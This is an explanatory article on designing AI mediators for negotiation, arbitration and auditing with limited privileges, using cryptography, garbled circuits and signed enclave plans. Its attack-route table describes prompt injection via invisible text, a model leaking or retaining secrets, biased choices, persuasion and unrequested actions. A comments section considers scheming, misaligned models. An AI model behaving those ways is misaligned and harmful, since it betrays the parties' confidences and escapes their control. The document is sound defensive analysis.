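# Limiting an AI mediator's privileges with cryptography and stateless design

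## What an AI mediator is trusted with, and how that trust can be abused

An AI mediator is an AI system that takes private information from several parties and returns a result to them, such as a proposed deal, a ruling on a dispute or an audit finding. A party may be a person, a firm, a state or an AI delegate acting for one of these. The result depends on information from all the parties, which each would rather not show the others, so they have to trust the mediator with it. Techniques from cryptography, hardware security and software design can reduce how much they have to trust the mediator by limiting what it sees, what it keeps and what it can influence.

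The word "mediator" can refer to the model or its operator. The model is the trained neural network, in practice usually a large language model (LLM), that reads the inputs and produces the answer. The operator is whoever owns or manages the machines the model runs on. Parties can have good reason to trust one and not the other, but a trustworthy model or operator alone gives them little protection. The operator may read their files even if the model behaves well, and an honest operator may still run a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims other than those the parties agreed on.

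### Why parties want a trusted third party

Andrew Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982) describes two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing anything more about their wealth. Each could tell a mutual friend how much they have, and she could name the richer one. But she would then know both fortunes. She could repeat them, name the wrong person, or keep the figures and use them later, and neither millionaire could easily tell.

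In Yao's general version, several people each hold a private number, x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₘ. They want to compute some function f(x₁, …, xₘ) without revealing anything about their own numbers beyond what the result reveals. He proved that they can do this without the friend, by exchanging messages built on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers now call such protocols secure multiparty computation (MPC). One application in his paper is very close to mediation. Alice wants to sell Bob a house, and each has a negotiating strategy in mind. The outcome is either no deal or a sale at some price, and each learns only what that outcome implies about the other's strategy.

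An AI mediator is attractive when nobody can write down the function f. Comparing two fortunes is easy to specify, but deciding whether a late delivery breached a contract, or which of forty clauses two firms would each happily concede, takes reading and judgement.

Yao also noted that no protocol can stop Alice from behaving as if she had a different number. At best, a protocol can make this the only way she can cheat. The same limit applies to every kind of mediator.

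### Proposed and early uses

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oly Sourbut, Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar on 5 April 2026. It describes six technologies that might help groups reach and keep agreements. Three of them clearly put an AI in the friend's position.

In automated negotiation, each side has an AI delegate, and the delegates talk through a neutral mediator. The mediator hears private information from everyone, then searches for and proposes deals that all sides would like. In arbitration, contracts include a clause that sends disputes to an AI adjudicator. It takes evidence from each side over private channels, rules, and in some versions enforces the ruling by releasing money from escrow, with human appeal available. In confidential monitoring,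 one organisation wants to prove something to another without opening its files. They jointly engage an AI auditor, which reads the first organisation's data and reports its findings to both. The operator then deletes the auditor's copy of the data.

The paper says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist today, and that full AI arbitration would require more neutrality than anyone can yet achieve. It suggests starting with office thermostats and informal disputes. It also warns that confidential deal-making would help price-fixers and coup plotters too.

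*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an LLM mediator that talks privately with each negotiator beforehand to help them prepare. The paper compares this system with a human mediator in two studies of a quarrel between roommates. The stakes are low, but both sides speak to the system in confidence.

### A small sale

A simple house sale illustrates most of what can go wrong. The seller will take no less than 400, and the buyer will pay no more than 600. Both limits are whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and neither person knows the other's. Each gives their limit to the mediator, which reports whether a deal is possible and, if so, at what price.

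The zone of agreement, the set of deals that every party would accept, runs from 400 to 600. It contains 201 possible prices, which split the gains very differently. At 500, the seller and the buyer each do 100 better than their limit. At 590, the seller does 190 better and the buyer only 10, but the buyer would still accept.

Even an honest answer reveals some information. Suppose the parties know that the mediator always splits the difference between their limits, and it announces 500. The seller, whose own limit is 400, can work out that the buyer's was 600. Yao's standard of privacy permits this because the seller learns only what she can infer from the result and her own limit, which in this case includes the buyer's exact limit.

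Lying can also get a party a better price. Under the same rule, a seller who claims a limit of 450 gets 525 instead of 500. If she claims 610, there is no sale, although both sides would have gained from one. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes do best by misrepresenting their position to the mediator, unless the mediator gives up many good deals to prevent it. It hopes for arrangements in which lying rarely helps, or in which it is hard to see when it would. The usual reason for doubting that anyone can do much better is a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a sale between one buyer and one seller. Encryption and secure hardware do not change the incentive to lie.

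### Eight attack routes

A party that states a false limit misuses its own information. The table instead lists eight ways to abuse the mediator's position, grouped by where the threat starts.

| Attack route | Starts with | What it looks like in the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reading | Operator | An employee of the firm running the servers copies the buyer's limit of 600 and sells it to the seller. |
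| Substitution | Operator | The parties approved one model, and the operator quietly runs a different one. |
| Manipulation by a party | Party | The buyer sends in a surveyor's report containing invisible text that tells the mediator to set the lowest price the seller would take. |
| Disclosure | Model | The mediator mentions to the seller that the buyer could go well above 500. |
| Carry-over | Model | The mediator retains the figure of 600 and uses it against the same buyer in another sale a month later. |
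| Biased choice | Model | The mediator picks 590, which both sides accept, because it favours sellers. |
| Persuasion | Model | The mediator talks the buyer into raising his limit to 700 with a story about a rising market. |
| Unsanctioned action | Model | The mediator writes to the buyer's bank about a larger loan, which nobody asked it to do. |

The grouping is a simplification, since the routes can combine. The buyer's invisible text may cause the model to disclose the seller's limit, and an operator can bias the model's choice by slipping a sentence into the instructions. But the grouping separates problems that need different remedies. Encrypting the parties' limits so that the operator cannot read them will not correct a model that favours sellers, and a better model will not protect against an employee with access to the server's memory.

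Disclosure has been measured more than the other routes covered here, and it can happen without bad intent. *MAGPIE* (2025), a privacy benchmark, put LLM agents into simulated negotiations with a mixture of public and private facts. In one setting the agents had to infer which facts were sensitive, and in the other they had explicit instructions. The instructions lowered the leakage rate by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude 4.1 Opus and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) ran thousands of agents on a simulated social network for a simulated month. Agents were eight times as likely to give up sensitive information after watching another agent do so, and leakage stayed above 37.8% even with explicit privacy instructions. The paper reports violations of 45.30% for OpenAI's models, against 19.95% on an earlier single-turn test. Because the two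 tests are different, the change of setting may not account for the whole gap.

These agents were negotiators and members of a social network, not mediators, and the models in *MAGPIE* date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from the rates about a purpose-built mediator running on a current model. The direction of the findings is harder to dismiss. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group conversations, found that they leak substantially more there than in one-to-one conversations, and points out that each added participant makes it harder to track who may know what. A mediator has this problem by design because it holds secrets from every side at once. It is worth instructing the mediator to keep those secrets, but the parties should not rely on the instruction to prevent leaks.

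An operator might substitute a different model to save money as well as to rig an outcome. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a company selling access to a model could serve a smaller related model or a compressed copy to save on computing costs, or might reroute requests when its servers are busy. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats substitution on only a small fraction of requests as the hard case to detect, because most responses remain genuine. It assumes that the dishonest provider picks those requests at random, but a mediator's operator has no reason to do so. It could run the agreed model in every trial and every small sale, and substitute another only in a negotiation valuable enough to rig.

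A party can try to manipulate an AI mediator because the mediator's inputs come from people with a stake in the answer. LLMs take instructions and data through the same channel, as text, so a document can carry commands to the model that reads it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a similar setting, in which an AI judges applications for funding, and notes that an applicant's own submission can be used for this attack. The applicant can hide the commands in formatting, whitespace or quirks of character encoding, where a human reader would not see them. The paper calls defences an active area of research, which suggests that the problem is still unsolved.

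There is less direct evidence on biased choice and persuasion, but some on how actively AI mediators steer. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI and human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers. On the study's measure, the AI mediators averaged 0.38 trade-off suggestions and the humans 0.07. The AI also sent more messages proposing actions and changes to offers. Where the dispute left a lot of room for mutual gain, sellers scored more points with the AI than with a human mediator. These are strengths, and much of the reason for wanting an AI mediator. But a mediator that suggests more of the options also has more influence over which ones the parties consider, and they could mistake a slanted selection for ordinary helpfulness.

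### Whether to worry about the model or about those who manipulate it

A designer cannot tell from the eight routes where to start. Readers discussed a version of that question in the public comments on Forethought's sketches. One commenter observed that the piece framed misuse around bad human actors (colluding corporations, coup plotters, criminals). The commenter wrote that if AI systems were to negotiate, arbitrate, monitor and profile people's preferences, a misaligned or manipulated AI layer in those processes could be a powerful lever for influence or control.

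One author agreed that the concern was significant but said he worried more about manipulation, at least for now. Many of the applications could run on systems not much stronger than today's, while effective scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its real aims, would require significantly more capable ones. Weaker kinds of misalignment seemed to him much the same as a system not being good enough yet.

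Others questioned the timing. Forethought's own case is that coordination becomes more valuable, perhaps critical, as AI advances quickly, but that is also when scheming becomes a serious possibility. They asked whether people would keep using Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, once several stronger generations were available. The author thought it plausible, and suggested running older models in parallel and investigating any discrepancies. He conceded that large misalignment problems would be trouble if nobody was seriously tracking them. Another reply warned that even if the mediators stay simple, a separate, clever misaligned system might easily coordinate with obedient, less capable ones, so each new mediator would give it more to exploit. Elsewhere, a reader added that negotiation systems built on the same family of models would share its blind spots and favouritism.

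The disagreement depends on whether mediators will stay well behind the strongest models. If they do, the author's ordering looks right, and the leakage results support it, since those agents gave up secrets without anyone supposing that they schemed. That is harder to believe where the stakes are high, because a party to a large negotiation wants the mediator that finds the best deals, and institutions that rely on a mediator will tend to upgrade it. Some protections work either way. If the mediator can send the seller only a price, it cannot discuss the buyer's finances, whether the cause would have been incompetence, a planted instruction or a hidden aim. Protection against biased choices does depend on how capable the mediator is, because testing will probably expose bias in a weak model, while a capable one that conceals its aims may behave impeccably until an important sale.

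### Least privilege

When nobody can fully vouch for a component, an old principle in computer security is to limit what it can do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko's computer security course, *CSE 127* (2017), still taught the principle from the original page. The paper's two main reasons are that fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error, and that they leave fewer programs to audit if misuse is suspected. Both reasons rest on the observation that attempts to break into many different general-purpose systems had always succeeded. Preventing every unauthorised act is a negative requirement, so no amount of normal use can show that a system meets it.

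The mediator in the house sale needs very few privileges. It needs to receive two numbers and return either "no deal" or one of 1,024 prices. It doesn't need the parties' names, a memory of earlier sales, an internet connection or free text. Removing each of these prevents some abuse. For example, a buyer who can submit only a number between 0 and 1,023 can't include invisible text.

Most mediations need more than this. Saltzer and Schroeder define "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing the information. A mediator can never be fully confined in that sense, because it has to release a result. Monitoring requires even less confinement. In the same comments, Forethought's author was asked how an AI auditor would cope with easily produced synthetic evidence, and answered that it might have to investigate actively, perhaps with internet access and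 robots carrying cameras, to check that its entire surroundings weren't fake. Those powers would make an auditor harder to fool, but would also give it many more ways to do harm.

The principle does not settle a design by itself. A designer also has to ask which attack routes a proposed measure closes, which it leaves open, and what capability it removes. For example, a rule that the sale's mediator may return only "no deal" or a price stops it from persuading the parties with arguments. The mediator can still choose 590, or choose a price that signals the buyer's limit to a seller who knows the code. The rule also prevents the mediator from explaining the price, or from suggesting that the seller leave the furniture, as a good human mediator might when the two limits don't overlap.

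## Deciding which parts of the mediation need an AI

The house sale does not need an AI. Comparing two limits and halving their sum is arithmetic, which the buyer and seller can do between themselves with MPC. A designer's first step is to find the parts of a mediation that a fixed procedure can do and take the AI out of them.

### Adding secret numbers

The simplest building block of MPC is additive secret sharing. Suppose the buyer is three siblings, Anna, Ben and Cara, who can contribute 250, 200 and 150. They want to know what they can offer together without telling one another their savings. They agree to calculate modulo 1,024, which means subtracting 1,024 whenever a total reaches it.

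Each sibling splits their number into three shares. Anna picks two at random, 700 and 411, and sets the third to 163 so that all three add up to 250 modulo 1,024. She keeps the first and gives Ben and Cara one each. Ben and Cara split and share their own numbers in the same way. Each sibling then adds up the shares they hold and announces the total.

| | Anna holds | Ben holds | Cara holds |
|---|---|---|---|
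| Shares of Anna's 250 | 700 | 411 | 163 |
| Shares of Ben's 200 | 90 | 845 | 289 |
| Shares of Cara's 150 | 512 | 37 | 625 |
| Announced total | 278 | 269 | 53 |

The three announced totals add up to 600. The one share of Anna's number that Ben has seen is 411, and he was equally likely to see any other number from 0 to 1,023, whatever her savings. If Ben and Cara work together, they can subtract their own numbers from 600 to find Anna's, but they could do that from the result alone.

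Addition is easy because each sibling can add their own shares without messaging the others. Multiplying or comparing shared numbers takes more messages, since the answer depends on combinations of shares that no one sibling holds.

### Comparing two limits

Two people can find out whether the buyer's limit is at least the seller's with a garbled circuit, a technique that also goes back to Yao. They first write the question as a circuit of logic gates. In ten binary digits, the seller's 400 is 0110010000 and the buyer's 600 is 1001011000. The circuit runs from the lowest digit to the highest and keeps a provisional answer c, which starts at 1 for "yes". At each position, with b for the buyer's digit and s for the seller's, it replaces c with

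b XOR ((b XOR c) AND (s XOR c)).

XOR gives 1 when two digits differ, and AND gives 1 when both are 1. If b and s are equal, c stays the same. If they differ, c becomes b, so a higher digit overrides the lower ones. After ten positions, c is 1 exactly when the buyer's limit is at least the seller's. Each position takes one AND gate and three XOR gates, so the comparison takes 10 AND gates and 30 XOR gates.

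The seller then garbles the circuit so that the buyer can run it without seeing the digits inside:

1. For every wire, she picks two random 128-bit strings, called labels. One stands for 0 and the other for 1, and only she knows which is which.
2. For each AND gate, she makes a table with four rows, one for each pair of inputs. Each row contains the right output label, encrypted so that only someone with both matching input labels can open it. She shuffles the rows.
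3. She sends the buyer the tables and the labels for her own ten digits, which look like random strings to him.
4. The buyer gets the labels for his digits by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which she offers two strings, he receives the one he chooses, and she does not find out which he chose.
5. He opens one row at each gate and carries the label he finds to the next. The seller has told him which final label means "yes", so he can read the answer and tell her.

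The XOR gates need no tables, because if the two labels on every wire differ by the same secret string, the buyer can XOR the labels he has. That leaves ten tables of four 16-byte rows, or 640 bytes. Splitting the difference takes another ten AND gates to add the limits, and ten more to blank out the price when there is no deal. About thirty AND gates can therefore replace the whole mediator in the house sale. In principle anyone could write a language model as a circuit too, but it would be much larger.

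This basic version protects only against people who follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should. A dishonest seller could garble a different circuit, one that returns the top digit of the buyer's limit, and the buyer would not notice. Stronger versions require each side to give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed the protocol and reveals nothing else.

### When the parties can do without a mediator

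A mediator can also get people to act in ways they would not choose separately. Game theorists have studied when the parties can achieve the same result without a mediator, and the answer depends on what the mediator does for them.

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators that offer to act on the parties' behalf. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. A mediator can resolve this by promising to cooperate for both players if both sign up, and to defect for anyone who signs up alone. Signing up then never leaves a player worse off, and if both sign up, they cooperate. This is an example of a mediated equilibrium, in which the players prefer delegating to playing for themselves. The mediator has no secrets and makes no judgements, so an escrow program with a single conditional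 rule could replace it. Messages between the players could not replace it, because either player could promise to cooperate and then defect.

Players can replace a mediator that only gives private advice with a conversation among themselves, as Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000). Their example is the game of Chicken, in which each of two players either dares or backs down. If both back down, they get 4 each. If one dares, the darer gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they get nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who dares gives each player 3 on average. A mediator can raise that to 3⅓ by choosing at random among the three outcomes in which at least one player backs down, and telling each player only their own move. A player told to back down doesn't know whether the other will dare, and expects 2.5 from either move, so has no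 reason to disobey. A player told to dare gets the maximum by obeying.

To replace this mediator, one player shuffles the list of three outcomes, encrypts both players' moves in each, and sends the list to the other player. He picks an outcome without knowing which it is, re-encrypts her move so that she can't tell where in the list it came from, and returns it for her to decrypt. She then reveals all of his moves in the shuffled list, and he reads the one he picked. The exchange takes five messages once proofs are added to guard against cheating. It relies on both players having limited computing power, since a player with unlimited power could break the encryption.

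With more parties, some may collude and others may behave unpredictably. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) allows for up to k self-interested colluders and up to t others who may do anything, because of malice, faulty computers or unexpected preferences. It works out how many parties, n, a protocol needs to replace a mediator. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) refines these thresholds and proves that below them some mediators cannot be replaced.

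| Parties needed | Conditions, besides private channels | Minimum n with k = 1, t = 0 | Minimum n with k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | None | 4 | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a way to punish cheats | 3 | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | A broadcast channel | 3 | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | 2 | 5 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | 2 | 3 |

In the last three rows the replacement is approximate, meaning a party may gain by cheating, but only by an amount the designer can make as small as they like. The 2006 paper also gave a threshold of k + 2t for cryptography with a punishment, which would make four parties enough for one colluder and one faulty party. The later paper showed that four are not enough unless they also have the directory.

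The directory of keys matters because someone has to run it. Abraham and colleagues concede that their protocols move trust from the mediator to the communication channels and, in some cases, to this directory, but they argue that people may find those easier to trust than an intermediary. That seems right for an AI mediator, since the directory contains no secrets about the negotiation and anyone can check their own entry.

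Parties can still lie about their inputs, so Abraham and colleagues add the condition that parties can compute a function together only if they would have given honest inputs to a trusted mediator. The siblings' sum fails this condition if Anna wants to be the only one who knows the right total. She can enter 300 instead of 250, so that the others think they have 650 in total, and then subtract 50 to get the real total of 600.

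### When one side quits early

In the garbled circuit, the buyer reads the answer first. If the price is 500, he can work out that the seller would take 400. He can then claim that his computer crashed and offer her 410.

Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) that no protocol can rule this out in general. His theorem concerns parties who flip a coin by exchanging messages. As Beimel, Omri and Orlov restate it in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, if at least half of the parties can be malicious, the malicious ones can bias the honest parties' coin by an amount on the order of 1/r in any protocol with r rounds. Stronger encryption doesn't help, because the attackers can follow every step correctly and only choose when to stop.

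Cleve's result also means that two people cannot compute every function fairly, so that either both get the answer or neither does. If they could, each could enter a random bit, and the XOR of the two would be a perfectly fair coin, which Cleve showed to be impossible. Cryptographers have since found completely fair two-party protocols for some simple functions, including comparisons over a small range of numbers, but an ordinary garbled circuit is not completely fair.

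One remedy is to bring in more people. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* showed that participants who share a broadcast channel can compute any function of their private inputs and reveal only the result, as long as fewer than half of them are faulty. The buyer and seller could therefore add a notary, who would hold shares of both limits but could read neither. Any two of the three could finish if the third quit. But any two could also pool their shares and read both limits, so the notary has to be someone who will not collude with either side.

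The parties can also punish whoever quits. In Chicken, Dodis and colleagues have the remaining player dare, which limits the quitter to at most 1. That threat is credible because once the quitter backs down, the player who dares gets 5. In other games, the threat to punish a quitter is often empty. A seller who threatens to call off the sale would lose her own gain of 100, and the buyer knows it. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, by Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, proves that in infinitely many two-player games, a mediator's advice benefits both sides and no cryptographic protocol can replace it without relying on empty threats. A deposit that the quitter forfeits is more credible, but someone has to hold the money.

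A cleverer approach is to hide which round reveals the real result. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, showed that self-interested parties can't share a result using a protocol with a fixed running time, but can using a randomised one. Abraham and colleagues extended this to two parties. In each round, both parties receive shares of the real result with probability α, and of a dummy otherwise, and can't tell which until they swap shares. If either party withholds its share, the other stops for good.

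In the house sale, the buyer gains 100 from finishing at 500 and might gain 190 by learning the price alone and then bargaining the seller down to 410. Withholding his share gives him that chance only with probability α, so he has no incentive to withhold it as long as 190α is at most 100, or α is at most about 0.53. But these gains depend on the two limits, which the protocol is supposed to hide, so the parties would have to choose a cautious value of α, such as 0.01. The protocol would then take an average of 100 rounds, which is practical for a circuit this small.

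All of this assumes that messages arrive on schedule. On a real network, nobody can tell a party who has quit from one with a slow connection. Even the ideal mediator in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) waits for inputs from only n − t parties before computing the result, so it may leave out an honest party whose input arrives late. With two parties, this would mean deciding a sale using only one person's limit.

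### What gets lost in a formal rule

A circuit can compute only what somebody has specified exactly. The seller can't enter "a family who will look after the garden" as a condition unless the parties agree on how to turn it into a number. If the buyer lowers his limit by 40 because a surveyor says the roof needs replacing, the circuit accepts the new limit without checking the reason, whereas a human mediator might ask to see photographs of the roof. The circuit also can't suggest a compromise when the limits don't overlap.

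The parties can recover some of this by listing the compromises in advance. Suppose the seller now wants at least 500 and the buyer will pay at most 480. They agree on a menu that also covers whether the furniture stays and whether the sale completes in one month or three. Each party has their own AI, which reads their papers, asks them questions and turns the answers into a private table of limits.

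The seller's AI finds that she is moving abroad. Clearing out the furniture would cost her 30, and two extra months would be worth 20 to her. The buyer's AI finds that the furniture would save him 25, but that waiting would cost him 15 in rent.

| Terms | Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture goes, one month | 500 | 480 | −20 |
| Furniture goes, three months | 480 | 465 | −15 |
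| Furniture stays, one month | 470 | 505 | 35 |
| Furniture stays, three months | 450 | 490 | 40 |

Each party checks their own column and enters it into the MPC. The agreed rule picks the row with the most room for agreement and splits the difference. The furniture stays, the sale completes in three months, and the price is 470. Nobody sees the complete table. The circuit is still tiny, at roughly 200 AND gates.

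The AIs read the files, and the arithmetic identified a deal that neither party could have found alone. But the arithmetic could only select a deal from the menu. An AI that had read both files might have noticed that the seller needs somewhere to store her car and the buyer doesn't drive, and suggested that the seller rent back the garage. The parties can add items as they think of them, but each proposal reveals something about the party making it. For example, asking for a leaseback suggests that the seller has nowhere to go. A shared AI could draft the menu using only public information. It would have no secrets to leak, but it could still favour one side by leaving items out.

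The choice of format can also favour one side. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2026), give an example in which two parties choose whether their AIs negotiate in free text or in a structured format. The party with the more powerful model prefers free text, while the party with a limited open-source model prefers structure. Both lose if they choose differently. The payoffs are invented, but the conflict is plausible, and it suggests that a firm with a much better model might resist a split design because the design would reduce its advantage.

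### Where the attack routes go

A split design removes most of the attack routes from the shared part. No central machine holds both files, so no operator can read them. The circuit carries no memory into another sale, cannot persuade the buyer, and has no access to his bank. Both parties can inspect the selection rule for bias before they start, and zero-knowledge proofs stop either side from substituting a different circuit. A table of numbers leaves no room for hidden instructions. The parties learn only what they can infer from the result, although even a yes or no reveals something.

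The same routes exist with the parties' own AIs. The buyer's AI might persuade him to set a limit of 700, email his bank, or undervalue the furniture. The company that hosts it might read his papers or secretly serve a cheaper model. If the seller supplies a survey containing invisible text, the text now targets the buyer's AI instead of a shared mediator.

The parties are still better off this way. Each AI knows only one side's secrets, and that side chose it, can check its table and can replace it. Once the menu is settled, the AI doesn't need to talk to the other side, so it avoids the kind of conversation in which LLM agents have leaked secrets in tests. If it fails, it usually harms the party who chose it most.

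That protection is much weaker if both parties use the same provider. One company would then hold both limits, much as the operator of a shared mediator would, and one misaligned model could fill in both columns. The parties may not know they share a provider, since neither has to tell the other which AI it uses. They could require each other to use different providers or to run models on their own machines, but whoever has to give up a better model would lose some capability.

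The choice of models can also affect how well both sides do. Madmon and Tennenholtz used the average results of 13 LLMs in simulated bargaining to work out which models two self-interested users would pick. Restricting both users to Google's Gemini models, except one outdated version, raised their combined payoff by about 11%. When the outdated version was allowed, another stable outcome was worse than having no restriction. The models are now old, and the agents bargained directly instead of filling in tables, so the figures are weak evidence about a split design. But they do suggest that letting each party choose its own AI can leave both worse off.

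Some mediations can't be divided this way. To decide whether a late delivery breached a contract, an arbitrator may have to compare the supplier's confidential emails with the customer's confidential production records, and neither side's AI can reduce its own side's records to a number without knowing what is in the other's. Fixed procedures can still check the filing deadlines, hold the disputed money and release it after the ruling. But whoever makes the ruling has to read both sides' records, and if an AI does this, both sides have to accept the same model.

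## Agreeing on the model, the instructions and the permitted inputs

Suppose the late delivery is a machine part that arrives on 12 May, nine days after it was due, and the customer's production line stops. The contract excuses delays outside the supplier's control. The supplier's emails show why the part was late, and the customer's production records show whether the line had already stopped for another reason. Before either firm sends a file to an AI arbitrator, the two must agree on which model will read it, what question the model will answer and what each firm may submit.

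### A model as the third party

In January 2025, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind described this arrangement in general terms in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. They call it a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME). As in MPC, the parties want to use their private data to learn y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) and nothing more. They send the data to a model that can compute F well enough to satisfy them, instead of exchanging messages with each other.

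The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the inputs and output. For example, Yao's two millionaires could choose Google's open model Gemma and prompt it to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. They would limit the inputs to 32-bit integers and the output to those two words.

Shumailov and colleagues say the environment needs three properties. The model must be stateless, so that it cannot leak the data after the run or use earlier dealings against a party. Information must flow along explicit, fixed routes, and the parties must be able to verify that the right model, prompt and limits are in use. The model must also be trustworthy and capable, meaning that it can do the task and behaves as the parties expect. In an extreme version they picture, the parties X-ray a chip with the model built in, compare it with the blueprints, then seal it in a metal cage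 that blocks radio signals. They say all three properties are only partly achievable today.

The security of MPC and zero-knowledge proofs depends on mathematics and, in some protocols, on limits to collusion, whereas the security of a TCME depends on the model and its surroundings. But the computation a TCME needs depends on the length of the input and how much computation the model uses to process it, while the computation the cryptographic methods need depends on the size of the circuit. For a calculation as small as the one in the house sale, the circuit needs less. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that a digitally signed email has a certain date. Neither MPC nor a zero-knowledge proof helps decide whether a strike at a subcontractor was outside the supplier's control, unless someone writes the whole language model as a circuit.

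Shumailov and colleagues admit that their guarantees are "more heuristic and thus weaker" than cryptographic ones. Further research could narrow the gap but probably not close it, because a proof of correctness needs an exact definition of F, which an instruction in English does not provide.

They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task with an exact answer. For each of a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points, the model had to judge whether a proposed three-colouring was valid, meaning that no two linked points had the same colour. It was right 35% of the time. It was correct in 83% of the cases where it called a colouring valid, but it recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. The model is long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. A more durable finding is that it was better at writing code to check a colouring than at checking one itself, which supports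 giving the exact parts of a mediation to fixed procedures.

The prompt in that test also contains a mistake. It states that the colours are numbered from 1 to 3, but its example numbers them from 0 to 2. A model that took the first instruction literally would reject every colouring that used 0. This may or may not explain the low score. But specialists made this mistake in a short prompt about an unambiguous problem, and two firms in a dispute will find it harder to write a good prompt.

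### The signed plan

Duddu and He (2026), who built a system of this kind, point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that the original proposal did not give concrete details. Rinberg (2026) supplies many of them in *Auditor-in-a-Box*. In his design, two parties sign a plan, and an enclave (a hardware-isolated area of a processor) carries it out.

The plan is a graph whose nodes are inputs, computing steps and outputs, and whose links determine what passes from one node to the next. A computing step can be Python code, which both parties sign word for word, or a call to a named open model with written rules. The parties sign each node and the graph's structure, so neither can change a node without the other's signature. They then encrypt their data so that only the enclave can read it, and the hardware attests to the code that is running.

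For the late delivery, a plan might look like this:

| Step | Type | What both firms sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | From the supplier: up to 200 emails sent between 1 March and 12 May, each with at most 5,000 characters of plain text |
| 2 | Input | From the customer: for each hour, a date, a time and the number of units made, from 0 to 10,000 |
| 3 | Code | Reject any file that breaks these limits, and delete invisible characters |
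| 4 | Model call | The exact version of the model, the delivery clause of the contract and the wording of the question |
| 5 | Code | Pass on only "breach", "no breach" or "cannot decide" |
| 6 | Output | The same answer to both firms |

Rinberg's worked example follows the same pattern. A user of a fictional AI lab submits her chat messages, and the lab may ask only what percentage of the conversations are about work. The enclave checks the question against the agreed rules, classifies the messages, and removes personal details and any group smaller than three. The lab receives only the totals.

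A plan can also authorise a range of questions instead of one. In Rinberg's monitoring design, the lab submits its own question and a model checks whether it falls within a published policy. According to *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a companion paper, the enclave never evaluates an out-of-scope query, and widening the scope requires new signatures from both sides. This protection depends on the model classifying questions correctly. A lab that wanted to learn about its users' politics could look for a phrasing that the model classifies as a safety question. A fixed list of questions would prevent this, but the lab could not then ask about dangers it hadn't foreseen when it signed.

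The prototype runs example plans in a real enclave, but it is not ready for a real dispute. Anyone can sign in as both parties and read each side's data, and Rinberg says that no counterparty has tried to break it.

### Negotiating the wording

Rinberg compares agreeing on a plan to drafting a contract, where one side writes a draft and the two sides take turns revising it. He would like something similar to a shared document editor, with tools that show how a prompt will behave on data nobody has seen yet.

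The wording can decide the case. If the part was late because a subcontractor's staff went on strike, the supplier will want to ask whether the delay was "outside the supplier's control", and the customer will want to ask whether the supplier "could have prevented or planned for" it. Once the dispute has begun, both firms know which version helps them, and they may never agree. They would find it easier to sign the plan with the original contract, when neither knows who will be late or why, but the model it names may then be several years old when they need it.

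Trying a plan on invented data helps expose bad wording. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a similar procedure for audits. The auditor downloads mock versions of the confidential data, uses them to write the audit code, and sends the code to the model's owner and any third parties for approval. The code runs on the real data only if all of them consent. The two firms could each write some fictional disputes and see how the model rules.

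In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says such testing could justify a good deal of trust, since both sides can test the model in their own labs as often as they like. If the model decides 3,000 mock disputes without a mistake, they can be 95% confident that it errs less than once in a thousand on disputes like those. But they learn nothing about how it handles a document written to fool it. Schneier assumes that both sides want the true answer, and in March 2025 he called the whole idea "still mostly science fiction".

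### Appealing a wrong finding

The model will sometimes get the answer wrong, however well the firms word the question. Rinberg's remedy is based on the observation that if a finding against someone is false, some further fact would disprove it, and the accused party has a strong incentive to produce that fact.

Rinberg proposes two kinds of appeal. The accused can make a minimal correction to the data and run the plan again, for example by fixing a typing error that triggered the finding. Or they can propose another question whose answer would clear them, such as whether a name that looks like a public figure's is really the name of a product. Both kinds run inside the enclave under signed prompts, to prevent the accused from smuggling data out and the accuser from prying further. Because appeals make false alarms easy to fix, Rinberg would set the model to accept more of them in order to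 miss fewer real violations.

A dishonest party could keep appealing until some small edit changed the answer. To expose this, the enclave records every rejected query and every appeal, successful or not, in a public ledger that nobody can erase. The entry for a successful appeal includes a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A cheat's string of failed appeals would stand out from the occasional correction expected of an honest party.

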